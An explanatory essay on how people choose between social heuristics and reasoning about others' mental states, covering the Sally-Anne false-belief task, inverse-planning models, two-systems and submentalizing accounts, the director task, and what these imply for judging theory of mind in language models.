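# Heuristics and mental-state reasoning in human social life, and how to judge theory of mind in machines

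## Mental-state reasoning, heuristics and the question about machines

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain, predict or influence behaviour by attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and then mainly in young children. In the 2020s, computer scientists began to test for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People do not always use this capacity when dealing with others. They rely on habit, convention and rules of thumb for much of social life, and an onlooker often cannot tell whether a person acted on one of these or reasoned about mental states.

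*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives an office example that involves both heuristics and mental-state reasoning. The air conditioning has broken, and a woman asks the man at the next desk, who is deep in his work, to open the window for her. He gets up to do it. He doesn't need to think about her mental state, because people open windows in hot rooms and colleagues do each other small favours. Then he notices that she sits closer to the window and that he will have to walk past her to reach it, so the request puzzles him. She may be too lazy to get up, or she may know of a company rule about windows that he doesn't. To explain the request, he has to work out what she wants and believes.

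For the first few steps he followed a social heuristic, a low-effort rule that predicts or guides social behaviour without working out the other person's mental states. Once puzzled, he switched to mental-state reasoning, which psychologists also call "mentalizing", using his theory of mind to represent what she might want or know. Some social heuristics are scripts, the standard sequences of actions that people follow in a shop or an office. Van der Meulen and colleagues also count stereotypes, as when someone who has met one snob assumes he knows how the next will behave. On their account, people use such shortcuts by default, partly because inferring mental states takes a lot of effort, and switch to mental-state reasoning only when a shortcut runs into a problem.

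In their other example, a man opens a door for a colleague. He may have reasoned that she wants to get through and that he would like to stay on good terms with her, or he may simply always open doors. These two processes have almost nothing in common, but neither the colleague nor a bystander can see any difference.

Writers use "mentalizing" and "theory of mind" in different ways. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, found that 66% of a panel of specialists treated the two terms as strict synonyms. They recommend "mentalizing" for the ability and "theory of mind" for exercising it in one particular way, by applying everyday psychological knowledge. Four fifths of the panel agreed, though no definition in their lexicon had unanimous support. In the older usage, "theory of mind" means the ability itself. That usage goes back to the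 psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced the term in 1978, and *At the heart of human communication*, a recent review of work on language and theory of mind, still reports it as the general definition. Whichever term a writer prefers, the ability and a particular use of it need separate names.

### The false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff showed chimpanzees people with a problem, such as reaching for bananas that hung too high, and the animals often predicted the sensible next move, such as the person fetching a box to stand on. The chimpanzees could have been mind-reading, or they could have learned to associate familiar actions with their outcomes. Hedger and Fabricius recount in *True Belief Belies False Belief* (2011) that the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a clear test would have to make the observer predict a mistake.

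Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. It may expect the other to look in the basket merely because the chocolate is there. If the searcher's belief is true, a correct prediction cannot show whether the observer relied on that belief or on the facts, because both lead to the same prediction; they lead to different predictions only when the belief is false.

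The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this logic into a test for children in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced the version that became standard, which runs as follows.

1. The child meets two dolls, Sally and Anne, and shows that she can tell them apart.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box.
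4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks: "Where will Sally look for her marble?"
5. Two control questions follow: where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

A child who points to the basket passes. A child who points to the box has answered from her own knowledge. The control questions make sure that a wrong answer does not come from losing the thread of the story. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, with an average age of four years and five months, 23 passed on both of two trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, and every one of the 16 pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the children who passed had predicted what the doll would do from what the doll believed. (They also concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, a reading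 that van der Meulen and colleagues consider heavily flawed.)

The correct answers alone don't justify the conclusion drawn about the children who passed. A child could know only that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so the child would point to the basket and pass without representing Sally as taking anything to be true. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, a looking-time study, names this rule as a rival explanation of its own results. The rule needs only a record of who was facing what and when, so the word "saw" doesn't make it a rule about mental states. Baron-Cohen and colleagues themselves held that children can solve line-of-sight problems with spatial skills alone, without imputing beliefs to anyone.

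Defenders of the test fairly reply that children pass other versions where this rule doesn't help. In one, an experimenter shows a child that a sweet packet holds a pencil, closes it, and asks what a newcomer who never saw anything go in will think is inside. Scott and Baillargeon's *Which Penguin Is This?* (2009) quotes Perner and Ted Ruffman, who wrote that conclusions from the standard task hold only because four-year-olds succeed "in a variety of belief-inducing situations".

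Hedger and Fabricius answer with two rules that also cover the sweet packet: someone who cannot see a thing does not know about it, and someone who does not know gets it wrong. Sally cannot see the marble when she returns, so a child using these rules expects her to look in the wrong place. With two containers, there is only one wrong place, so the child reaches the right answer by elimination after crediting Sally with ignorance. The table shows where a child using each way of thinking would expect Sally to look, first in the standard task and then in three variations, the last of them invented here for illustration.

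| What the child goes by | Anne moves the marble to the box | The same, with a third, empty container | Anne takes the marble out, then puts it back in the basket | Anne moves the marble to the box and tells Sally by telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the marble is | Box | Box | Basket | Box |
| Where Sally last saw it | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally can't see it, so she will get it wrong | Basket | Basket or third container | Box | Basket |
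| What Sally believes | Basket | Basket | Basket | Box |

Only the first row fails the standard task. Fabricius and his co-workers tried several forms of the two middle variations on children. Across three studies of more than 150 five- and six-year-olds, many who passed the standard task chose the irrelevant third option when given one. In further studies with 108 children, performance on true-belief stories followed a U-shape: three-year-olds did fairly well, presumably by reporting reality, four- and five-year-olds did worse, and older children did better again. By Hedger and Fabricius's count, about 75% of children pass the standard tasks when they turn five, but only about 35% show an understanding of belief once the shortcut stops working. According to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021), later work in the same line puts reliable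 understanding at age six or seven.

Other researchers dispute that age. Perner and a colleague ran a simpler three-option test and took their results to refute the idea, but Fabricius's group says it could not replicate them. The 1985 experiment also poses a small difficulty for the idea. In its second trial, 23 of the 27 preschoolers chose the correct place out of three, more than if they had only ruled out the object's real location and guessed between the other two. However, they may have disregarded the unused box, and the "last saw" rule would also have given the correct answer. The table does not depend on how this dispute ends, because a correct answer to the standard question is compatible with at least three ways of reaching it, two of which involve no reasoning about belief.

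### Having the capacity and using it

A wrong answer is no easier to interpret than a right one. Scott and Baillargeon break success on the Sally-Anne task into three processes. Children must represent Sally's false belief, use that representation when asked the question, and resist answering from their own knowledge. A child could manage the first and fail at either of the others. Bloom and German add that three-year-olds also fail a task that doesn't require reasoning about mental states, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the photograph shows.

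Small changes in a task can greatly affect the result. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* (Scott and Roby, 2015) describes an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-olds passed a pointing version of the false-belief task. The object had been removed from the scene, so the children were less tempted to point to its real location, and they had practised on two easy "where" questions. Children who had only one practice question failed. It is unlikely that the children who passed learned the concept of belief from one extra question about an apple.

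Scott and Roby's own experiment instead made an easy task harder. They read a picture-book story about a mistaken character to 56 three-year-olds and measured which of two final pictures the children looked at longer. When the story was clear, the children preferred the picture that fitted the character's false belief. When the wording was ambiguous, only those in the top quarter for verbal skill did. Scott and Roby take this as evidence of a capacity that children can show only when the task leaves them enough attention and language skill to use it, although a looking preference, like pointing, may have more than one cause. Adults are open to similar interference. In an experiment that Scott and Roby report, adults looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search, but those who also had to attend to a stream of spoken letters did not, although they had surely not lost the concept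 of belief.

So a person may have theory of mind and not use it, because the task is too demanding or because a simpler rule is enough. An adult who has read hundreds of novels can answer the Sally-Anne question with the "last saw" rule as easily as a child can. A single test score doesn't separate what someone is able to do from what she did this time, or from whether she could handle the task's other demands. Bloom and German note that typical three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the test, yet the two groups differ greatly in how they talk, pretend and deal with other people.

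Bloom and German nonetheless think that success is informative even where failure is not, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. A pass would be notable, but given the rules in the table, it would not yet show that the child or chimpanzee was reasoning about beliefs.

### Why researchers give children's tests to machines

A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to questions and instructions. Nobody has to write rules about minds into it. But its training text is full of people who misunderstand one another, and in children the development of language is closely linked to that of theory of mind. For that reason van der Meulen and colleagues, though sceptical on the whole, do not think it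 absurd that some theory of mind could emerge from training on language.

Researchers choose tests partly for convenience. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that specialists wrote the existing items, often using careful statistical controls and trials with people. The items are also easy to convert to text, and human scores exist for comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as agents, still lists the false-belief test among the most widely used ways of studying theory of mind in humans. Large models pass the classic forms of this test, but researchers disagree about what that means.

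The dispute rests on a common view that human social life depends on reasoning about other people's mental states. *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)* states a strong version of this view, that almost all children and adults regularly read minds in everyday social interaction. Quesque and colleagues open their lexicon by stating that daily social interaction relies crucially on understanding what others think and feel. Hu and colleagues extend the view to machines, and find it reasonable to expect theory of mind in any agent that can socialise at a human level.

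They are much warier of test scores. They argue that researchers move too readily from "passes the Sally-Anne task" to "can attribute false belief" and then to "has theory of mind". They compare this with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its sensory field. The robot would pass, but we would not have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for people.

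The assumption has two steps. The first is that good social performance in people rests on mental-state reasoning. The second is that equal performance in a machine is therefore evidence that the machine also reasons about mental states. The robot at the mirror gives a reason to doubt the second step, since two systems can give the same answer by different means. Experiments on people can test the first step. The man who set off for the window did what his colleague asked before he had considered her mental state. A machine that did the same favour equally well would have matched him at a task for which he had not needed theory of mind.

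## Why inferring mental states is costly, and what can replace it

The man who set off for the window saved himself some work by not thinking about his colleague's mind. Computer models of mental-state reasoning give the clearest idea of how much work this avoids. Many of them use inverse planning. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to an action, and inverse planning works back from an observed action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a sensible plan.

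*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hungry student. His campus has two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

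In its simplest form, the calculation behind such a judgement is:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the probability the observer gave to a combination of belief and desire before seeing anything. The middle term is the probability that a person with that belief and desire would act as the student did. To find it, the observer has to work out what such a person would sensibly do. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that the products still need rescaling to add up to one.

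Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer considers two desires (Mexican or Korean food) and two beliefs (the Mexican truck is round the corner, or it isn't), and starts out thinking all four combinations equally likely. A student who wants Mexican food and expects to find it walks past the Korean truck nine times in ten. With any other combination, he does so one time in ten. Once the observer sees the student walk past the Korean truck, the probability that the student wants Mexican food and expects to find it rises from 0.25 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.75.

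The full model also covers what the student can see from each point, how that changes his beliefs, and the small effort of every step. Baker and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked one of these parts and with a set of simple motion cues, such as "he wants what he walks towards". They found that each part helped the model match people's ratings. But they had asked participants to rate the student's beliefs and desires, so the match is good evidence that people can make these inferences when asked, and much weaker evidence that they make them about every passer-by.

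### How the work grows

The food-truck scene is small enough to list every possibility, but larger scenes have many more. If a person may be right or wrong about each of five facts and may have any of four goals, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of beliefs and 32 × 4 = 128 hypotheses. The observer must solve a planning problem for each hypothesis before she can tell how well the person's action fits it. Each additional fact doubles the number of hypotheses, so ten facts give 4,096.

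In ordinary life, nobody gives us a list of possible explanations for what someone does. In *Spontaneous Mindreading*, Westra describes an argument that sceptics about everyday mental-state reasoning base on this. A man who takes the metro instead of driving may care about the environment, want to save on parking, or believe that someone is following him and hope to lose his pursuer on a crowded platform. The sceptics argue that such explanations are endless, so a person who had to search through them could never keep up with a conversation.

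A psychologist and a philosopher, Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?*, trace the cost to the kind of explanation that beliefs belong to. Their example is a woman who reaches for the salt because she saw white grains, took them for sugar and wanted to sweeten her pie. To explain her action this way, an observer has to do four things:

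- connect several causes, since what she saw affected what she believed, which combined with what she wanted;
- find the best explanation, when almost any fact might turn out to be relevant;
- see why the action was reasonable from her point of view;
- represent the content of her belief, which could be as intricate as any sentence.

Each of these probably takes attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

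The count of 128 assumes that the observer solves every plan in full, but other methods need less computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) assumes that the observed person plans a few steps, acts, and then plans a few more. The observer extends each partial plan only when a new action requires it. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) compares several Bayesian models on how well they predict human behaviour and how much computation they need. Such shortcuts make each hypothesis easier to check, but they don't address the sceptics' main complaint, which is about how to decide which hypotheses are worth considering.

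### Two systems for tracking beliefs

Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have two ways of keeping track of beliefs. One is flexible but slow, effortful and late to develop. It lets a person use any fact she knows to attribute any belief she could hold herself. The other is fast and undemanding but covers only a narrow range of cases. Infants and some animals may share it.

Apperly and Butterfill expected to find some signature limits in the tracking of beliefs, an idea they took from research on number. A signature limit is a peculiarity of a quick system that lets researchers tell when that system is at work. At 14 months, infants who have watched one, two or three objects go into a box tend to search for the right number, but after watching four go in they tend to search only once. Adults who have to judge quickly, without counting, also become imprecise beyond three or four. This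 limit comes from the quick system, not from anything about the number four.

To say where the limits should lie, they had to describe something simpler than a belief that could often serve the same purpose. They say a person *encounters* an object when it lies within a certain region around her, roughly what she could perceive from where she is. She *registers* the object at a place if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it somewhere else. An observer who tracks registrations expects people to look for things where they have registered them. Sally registered the marble in the basket, so the observer expects her to look there.

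This is very close to the "last saw" rule, and Apperly and Butterfill accept that it would be enough to pass the standard false-belief task. They still distinguish it from a rule about behaviour, which links one thing Sally does to the next, because a registration is something the observer attributes to Sally, and it can be wrong. It can also get mixed up with the observer's own view of where the marble is, which would be hard to explain if the observer had attributed nothing to her. They acknowledge that if tracking registrations is enough, it is unclear why three-year-olds fail when asked aloud. They suggest that the fast system may guide where children look while the slow one produces their spoken answers.

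Registrations connect people with objects and places, so they leave out how a person thinks of an object. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, but she would be surprised to see Clark Kent do it. An observer with only the fast system could not predict her surprise, since there is only one man to register. The same observer could not work out that a figure 9 on a table looks like a 6 to the person sitting opposite, or represent someone's belief that there is no ball in the cupboard. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) develops this reduced scheme further. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) reports the predicted mismatch in adults. When a character is mistaken about an object's identity, adults can look to the wrong place while correctly saying what the character will do.

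### Submentalizing

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that the fast system exists. In *Submentalizing* (Heyes, 2014), she argues that general processes such as attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks as if it came from thinking about mental states. She calls this submentalizing. In one well-known experiment, people count the dots in a picture more slowly when a human figure in it faces only some of them, as if they automatically registered what the figure sees. An arrow in place of the figure slows them by a similar amount. Heyes concludes that the figure, like the arrow, may just draw attention to one side.

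Submentalizing is easy to confuse with behaviour-reading, which uses rules about what people do. If a woman in a meeting turns her head towards the door, a colleague who reasons about her mind thinks she has heard someone coming. A behaviour-reader has learned that people who turn to the door often get up and leave, and expects her to do the same. With submentalizing, her movement draws the colleague's eyes to the door, as a swinging sign might have done, and he notices the visitor too, without predicting anything about the woman. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, says the main difference is that behaviour-reading starts only when someone perceives a scene as social, whereas submentalizing processes work on people and objects alike.

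Heyes thinks these processes are useful in everyday life, even if they are a nuisance in the laboratory. Two people carrying a sofa do better if each keeps track of where things are relative to the other's body, and she thinks they would gain little by also representing each other's beliefs. If one person's gaze draws another's to a puddle on the floor, both know about the puddle without having to think about what the other knew. She adds that the same processes can support deliberate reasoning about minds by picking out what another person is likely to have seen.

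Her argument is strongest against particular experiments. For each one she offers a rival explanation, often a different one, and proposes a better control to test it. Her argument is weaker as a general account of social life, because attention can lead two people to share a belief but doesn't give either of them a way to predict what the other will do when their beliefs differ.

### The case that belief tracking comes early, or can be fast

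Other psychologists think that both Heyes and the two-systems account underrate infants. They think people have a single system for reasoning about minds, possibly innate, that automatically represents beliefs from early in life. They argue that three-year-olds fail the spoken test because of its other demands, which is how Scott and Baillargeon explained failures on the Sally-Anne task.

This side has evidence that registration does not seem to explain. In an experiment that Low and colleagues discuss, 17-month-olds watched a thief steal a rattling toy while its owner was away and leave a silent toy in its place. The infants looked longer when the substitute looked different from the original. The experimenters took this to mean that the infants expected the thief to try to make the owner mistake one toy for the other. Low and colleagues reply that such a thief would be remarkably inept,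 since the owner could discover the theft by shaking the toy. They add that the conditions also differed in how often toys of a given appearance had rattled. This second point is more serious, because that difference could affect how long the infants looked, whatever they thought of the thief.

Apperly and Butterfill also object that innateness does not explain speed. A system that could attribute any belief would still have to search for the best explanation, whether it was innate or learned. Westra questions the assumption behind this objection, that a flexible process must be slow. He points out that vision is fast even though it draws on stored knowledge. In experiments with numerals, people who sat opposite a partner quickly took account of how a numeral looked to the partner, without being told to, but only when they had the right background knowledge about what the partner was doing.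 Westra suggests that they worked out once that "if I see 6, he sees 9" and then remembered it. He concludes that people mindread only as much as they have to.

Under his proposal, reasoning takes a person full effort the first time and almost none later. The proposal also makes reasoning harder to distinguish from its substitutes. Apperly and Butterfill mention a fencer who at first works out what an opponent expects and, after years of practice, responds directly to the movement of the blade. They allow that the fencer may by then no longer be making any inference about belief. It would be hard to tell from how quickly someone uses the remembered "he sees 9" whether it is still a thought about a mind or has become a rule about numerals.

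### The main substitutes and where they fail

The simplest substitute is to assume that other people know what we know. James is running towards the bus because it is about to leave, and an observer who also knows that it is about to leave does not need to work out what he believes. In the earlier example, this assumption replaces 32 possible sets of beliefs with one and cuts 128 hypotheses to four. The observer may still be working out what James wants, so she has skipped only part of the reasoning. She goes wrong whenever his information differs from hers, for instance if the driver has told her but not him that the bus is out of service. Adults often make this kind of mistake when they interpret what a speaker means. Later experiments examine it as belief neglect, which means predicting behaviour without taking beliefs into account, despite being able to do so.

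People can use roles and scripts to deal with strangers. A customer can order a meal knowing only that the man at the table is the waiter. Roles and scripts work less well when someone leaves the role or when it is unclear which script applies. Borg notes that a tennis player can read her opponent's serve from tiny body movements, but only because she assumes the opponent is playing tennis and not trying to hit her with the ball.

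People who rely on a stereotype predict what someone will do from the person's group instead of the situation. Borg imagines an observer who has noticed that girls in mixed maths classes raise their hands less often than boys, and who therefore expects Jill to keep hers down. But Jill is good at maths and wants women to be more visible in the subject, so she raises her hand. People can also keep applying a stereotype to someone who has repeatedly failed to fit it. Borg counts stereotypes as a form of thinking about minds, since their content is often mental ("snobs look down on people"), while van der Meulen and colleagues count them as shortcuts. Both can be right, because a ready-made belief about snobs' minds saves the work of finding out what a particular snob thinks.

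Much behaviour-reading relies on learned associations between cues and actions. When a hand closes round a cup, the observer expects the cup to go to the mouth because it usually has. In another of Borg's examples, Karthik, sweating in his gym clothes, is filling a glass with water. Anyone would expect him to drink it, but he and the observer saw a television programme the night before that recommended sugared water after exercise. She therefore expects him to carry the glass to the sugar, which she could not have predicted from an association between sweating and drinking.

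Borg's deeper objection to associations is that people need to think about minds to learn them. Suppose a hungry man leaves the food in front of him untouched. An observer may take this as evidence against the rule that hungry people eat, or as evidence for a rule that people leave food they dislike. To choose between them, she has to consider what he likes. This is a good argument that people would do badly if they only ever read behaviour, but, as Borg says, it doesn't show that they reason about minds each time they use a rule. A person may have needed some mental-state reasoning to learn a rule that she now applies without thinking.

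People who copy others don't have to work out what to do or what others think. But copying works only if the other person wants the same thing and knows how to get it. Someone who follows the crowd out of an unfamiliar station will usually reach the street, but if she keeps following, she will end up wherever the crowd is going, such as a football ground. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives some idea of how much understanding goals helps. It used a game in which players could watch another agent before acting. A model that inferred the other agent's goal and weighed the cost of watching finished with an average cost of 76.72, against 83.68 for a model that weighed the cost of watching but inferred no goal. The reduction of about 8% is useful but modest, and a player who found the inference hard might reasonably have done without it.

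Reciprocity rules need only a memory of what the other person did. The best known, tit for tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that very simple automata, which move between a few fixed states, can arrive at cooperation and coordination in this way, and hardly anyone would credit them with a theory of mind. But tit for tat cannot distinguish a mistaken defection from a deliberate one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, the other retaliates, and they keep defecting in turn. A player who could recognize the first defection as a mistake would not retaliate.

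### When reasoning is worth the effort

All these substitutes are right much of the time, so whether to use one depends on how much accuracy a person gives up and how much that matters. A simple rule expresses this. Reason about minds when

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy with the heuristic) × stake > effort cost

where the stake is what a correct prediction is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reasoning gives the right prediction 95% of the time, a correct prediction is worth 10 points and reasoning costs 1 point of effort. If the heuristic is right 90% of the time, reasoning gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. That is less than it costs, so the heuristic is the better choice although it makes more mistakes. If the heuristic is right only 60% of the time, reasoning gains 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points and is well worth it. The stake matters as much as the accuracy: even against the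 90% heuristic, reasoning pays once a correct prediction is worth more than 20 points.

In line with the rule, *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict* cites a finding that reasoning about what others think one thinks was an advantage in unpredictable negotiations, but that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits in simpler settings. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) defines real theory of mind as the ability to use both deliberation and heuristics flexibly and effectively.

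But a person can't apply the rule directly, because she would have to know how accurate her reasoning will be before doing any. She needs a sign, one she can notice with little effort, that the heuristic is about to fail. For the man at the window, the sign was that the request stopped making sense. Surprise is useful, but it often comes too late. A friend who assumes that Sally knows about the marble will notice nothing odd until Sally has gone to the wrong place.

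Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, build a similar comparison of gain and effort into a formal model. Their observer tries to reconstruct what another person has seen and heard, in what order and from whom. She generates one candidate account at a time, scores how well it fits the person's behaviour, and stops once she is confident enough or has reached the limit of her ability. In their main example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but a trusted friend has told Sam to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn. The observer considers whether Sam believes the label or his friend, and settles on the friend because Sam trusts him or her. Baker and colleagues' model can derive a person's belief from what they see, but not from what a friend has told them.

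The model also limits recursive depth, the number of layers of "I think that you think". The observer uses no more layers than she can manage herself, and no more than she believes the other person can manage. If she can manage three and thinks Sam can manage one, she stops at one. She also stops if another layer would add less to her confidence than a fixed threshold, κ, which Gurney and Marsella describe as the cost of further reasoning. In the popcorn bag example, one layer is enough.

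This defines when to stop more precisely than the rule above, but it doesn't cover when to start, which Gurney and Marsella leave to a separate process outside the model. Whoever runs the model also has to choose the value of κ, because it isn't derived from a measurement of anyone's effort.

### Can anyone measure the cost?

Unless researchers measure how much effort it takes to think about someone's beliefs, the rule could explain any behaviour, because they could choose the amount of effort afterwards. If a woman ignores her colleague's beliefs, they could say that thinking about them took too much effort, and if she considers them, that it was worth the effort.

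The problem is easy to avoid with computer models. *Satisficing Mentalizing* measures how much computation each model needs separately from how well it predicts. But we can't infer a person's effort from a program's running time. People may use a quite different method, and if Westra is right, the same inference can be hard for someone at one time and easy at another.

Apperly and Butterfill rely partly on the argument that if anything demands working memory, reasoning about beliefs surely does. Borg sees no reason why searching for the best explanation has to be slower or harder than other thinking. Reflection alone can't settle the disagreement, but there is evidence that doesn't depend on whether people chose to reason about beliefs. Experimenters can instruct everyone to judge a belief, then measure how long they take or how much worse they do while remembering a list of numbers.

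Even a good measure of this sort is in seconds or errors, but the rule needs it in the same units as the stake. One way to convert it would be to measure how much money people will give up to avoid a task that requires thinking about beliefs. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) gives a reason to examine such specific payments as well as overall results. All four of its models reproduced the total cost people ran up in a game, but only the one that combined inference about minds with a weighing of costs also matched what they spent on watching others. That spending was part of the game, though, whereas mental effort isn't recorded in any game's score.

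Researchers can test the rule if they set the value of effort in advance. Suppose reasoning takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point and improves accuracy by five percentage points. People should then switch to reasoning when the stake exceeds 20 points. If they still rely on the heuristic at a stake of 200, effort is probably not the reason, and they may never have noticed that the other person could be mistaken.

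## Laboratory tests of speed, effort and automaticity

A person who acts only on what she knows may be saving effort, or she may not have realized that another person knows less. Psychologists have tried to find out which by timing people, distracting them and recording where they look. In some experiments, participants must consider another person's view to do well. In others, that view is irrelevant to the task, and the experimenters look for signs that participants kept track of it anyway. Such signs would suggest that some mental-state reasoning is automatic, happening whether or not it is needed, and that a heuristic would therefore save people little effort.

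### Following instructions from someone who sees less

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues devised the director task, in which two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. One, the director, tells the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some compartments have a back, so only the participant can see what is inside. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), Keysar, Lin and Barr had participants hide an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a bag whose contents the director never saw. A cassette tape stood where both could see it. The director then asked for the tape, which could only mean the cassette. Although participants had every reason to know that the director couldn't be asking for the object they had hidden, about seven in ten adults tried to move the bag at least once in four such requests, and nearly half did so at least twice.

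*Reflexively Mindblind* (Lin, Keysar and Epley, 2010) examined the role of effort. People with less working memory were worse at interpreting requests from the director's point of view, and a second task that took up attention had a similar effect.

These experiments are good evidence that adults often start from their own view and need attention to do otherwise. But they don't show that someone who reached for the bag couldn't work out what the director meant. She may not have considered the director's view at all, or she may have considered it without applying it to the word "tape", or applied it a moment too late to stop her hand. These adults very probably knew that other people can be ignorant of something, but the mistake alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

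The effort may go into choosing whose view to go by, rather than into working out what the other person sees. Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond avatars and arrows*, describe a study in which adults judged what a figure in a picture could see while also doing a second task. The researchers who ran it concluded that people need attention to select a perspective, but then work out automatically what lies in that person's line of sight. If the same is true of the director task, distracted people reach for the bag because they go by their own view, not because the director's view is hard to work out.

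Success on the task is also hard to interpret, because a participant can do well by deciding at the start to ignore every closed compartment, without thinking about the director again. Paula Rubio-Fernández tested this objection in *The director task* (2017). She found that people could get top scores on the usual measures through selective attention alone, by concentrating on some objects and disregarding the rest. She also found, from how participants dealt with the director in conversation, that they did represent the director's mental states. Her results count against using the task's standard scores to measure theory of mind, but not against the idea that people use theory of mind during the task.

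The objection applies to the experiments on distraction too, because a second task could simply make it harder to ignore the closed compartments. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore checked for this in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence* (2010) by including control trials that kept the shelves but replaced the director with a rule about which compartments to ignore. Adolescents in their mid-teens followed the rule as well as adults did, but they made more mistakes than adults when they had to allow for a director. The task therefore requires more than selective attention, although selective attention may still be most of what it requires.

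People's own knowledge also affects their answers when there are no compartments to ignore. In *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) replaced the two containers of false-belief tasks such as Sally-Anne with a continuous space, which can reveal errors of a few centimetres even in adults who would never choose the wrong container. They asked 63 three-year-olds, 60 five-year-olds and 60 adults where a mistaken character would search for an object. Knowledge of the object's real location biased answers at every age, and the bias did not depend on how much attention or memory the task demanded.

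Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, found a related bias in where adults and preschoolers looked, and they think it is part of theory of mind itself. On their account, people reasonably start by attributing their own belief to others. In terms of inverse planning, the observer gives her own belief a high prior probability. If so, someone who reached for the bag was reasoning about the director's mind from a poor starting point. But assuming that others know what we know is also the simplest substitute for such reasoning. The director task can't show whether a participant made this assumption as a first step in reasoning about the director's mind or instead of reasoning about it.

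### Asking without warning

An experimenter can't find out whether people track beliefs when they don't have to just by asking about beliefs, because the question may itself prompt the reasoning. Phillips, Ong and colleagues mention an experiment with this problem in *A second look at automatic theory of mind*. Participants read about a woman who is looking for a hair dryer and approaches a drawer with perfume in it. They tended to accept, wrongly, that she approached the drawer because she wanted her perfume. They may have attributed this desire to her automatically as they read, or only when they judged the explanation, which required them to think about her mental states.

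In *Is Belief Reasoning Automatic?* (2006), Apperly and his colleagues showed adults scenes in which someone came to have a false belief about where an object was, and told them to follow the object. Occasionally, the experimenters asked an unexpected question about either the object's real location or the person's belief. Participants took longer to answer the questions about belief. These questions did not seem to be harder in themselves, because other participants, told to track the person's belief, answered both kinds equally fast. Apperly and his colleagues concluded that the first group had not worked out the belief until someone asked.

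Cohen and German questioned this in *Encoding of others' beliefs without overt instruction* (2009). When they shortened the wait between the events and the question, the delay in answering about beliefs disappeared. Perhaps people register a belief when they see it form and soon forget it if they have no use for it. The original result therefore shows that adults don't keep others' beliefs in mind for long without a reason, but not that they never register them.

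In *Theory of mind on demand*, Roth and Marsella (2026) propose that in everyday life people mostly form ideas about other minds when a situation calls for it and the benefit seems worth the effort, rather than in advance. People build these ideas mainly from templates they already have. Roth and Marsella call this reactive theory of mind. They asked 40 people online to give examples of the beliefs, goals, intentions, habits, preferences and opinions of six people or groups, including their mother, their best friend, the police and bus drivers in general, and to give a reason for each answer.

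The 865 usable answers were short, and many explanations were only a few words long. One participant thought a bus driver would believe that the public can be rude, because drivers see it every day. Another said that children have the goal of stealing sweets from the fridge and explained, "I had this goal as a child." Participants filled gaps in what they knew with a social role, their own experience or an invented detail, such as a driver who misses his family, and they were just as willing to do this for people they had never met.

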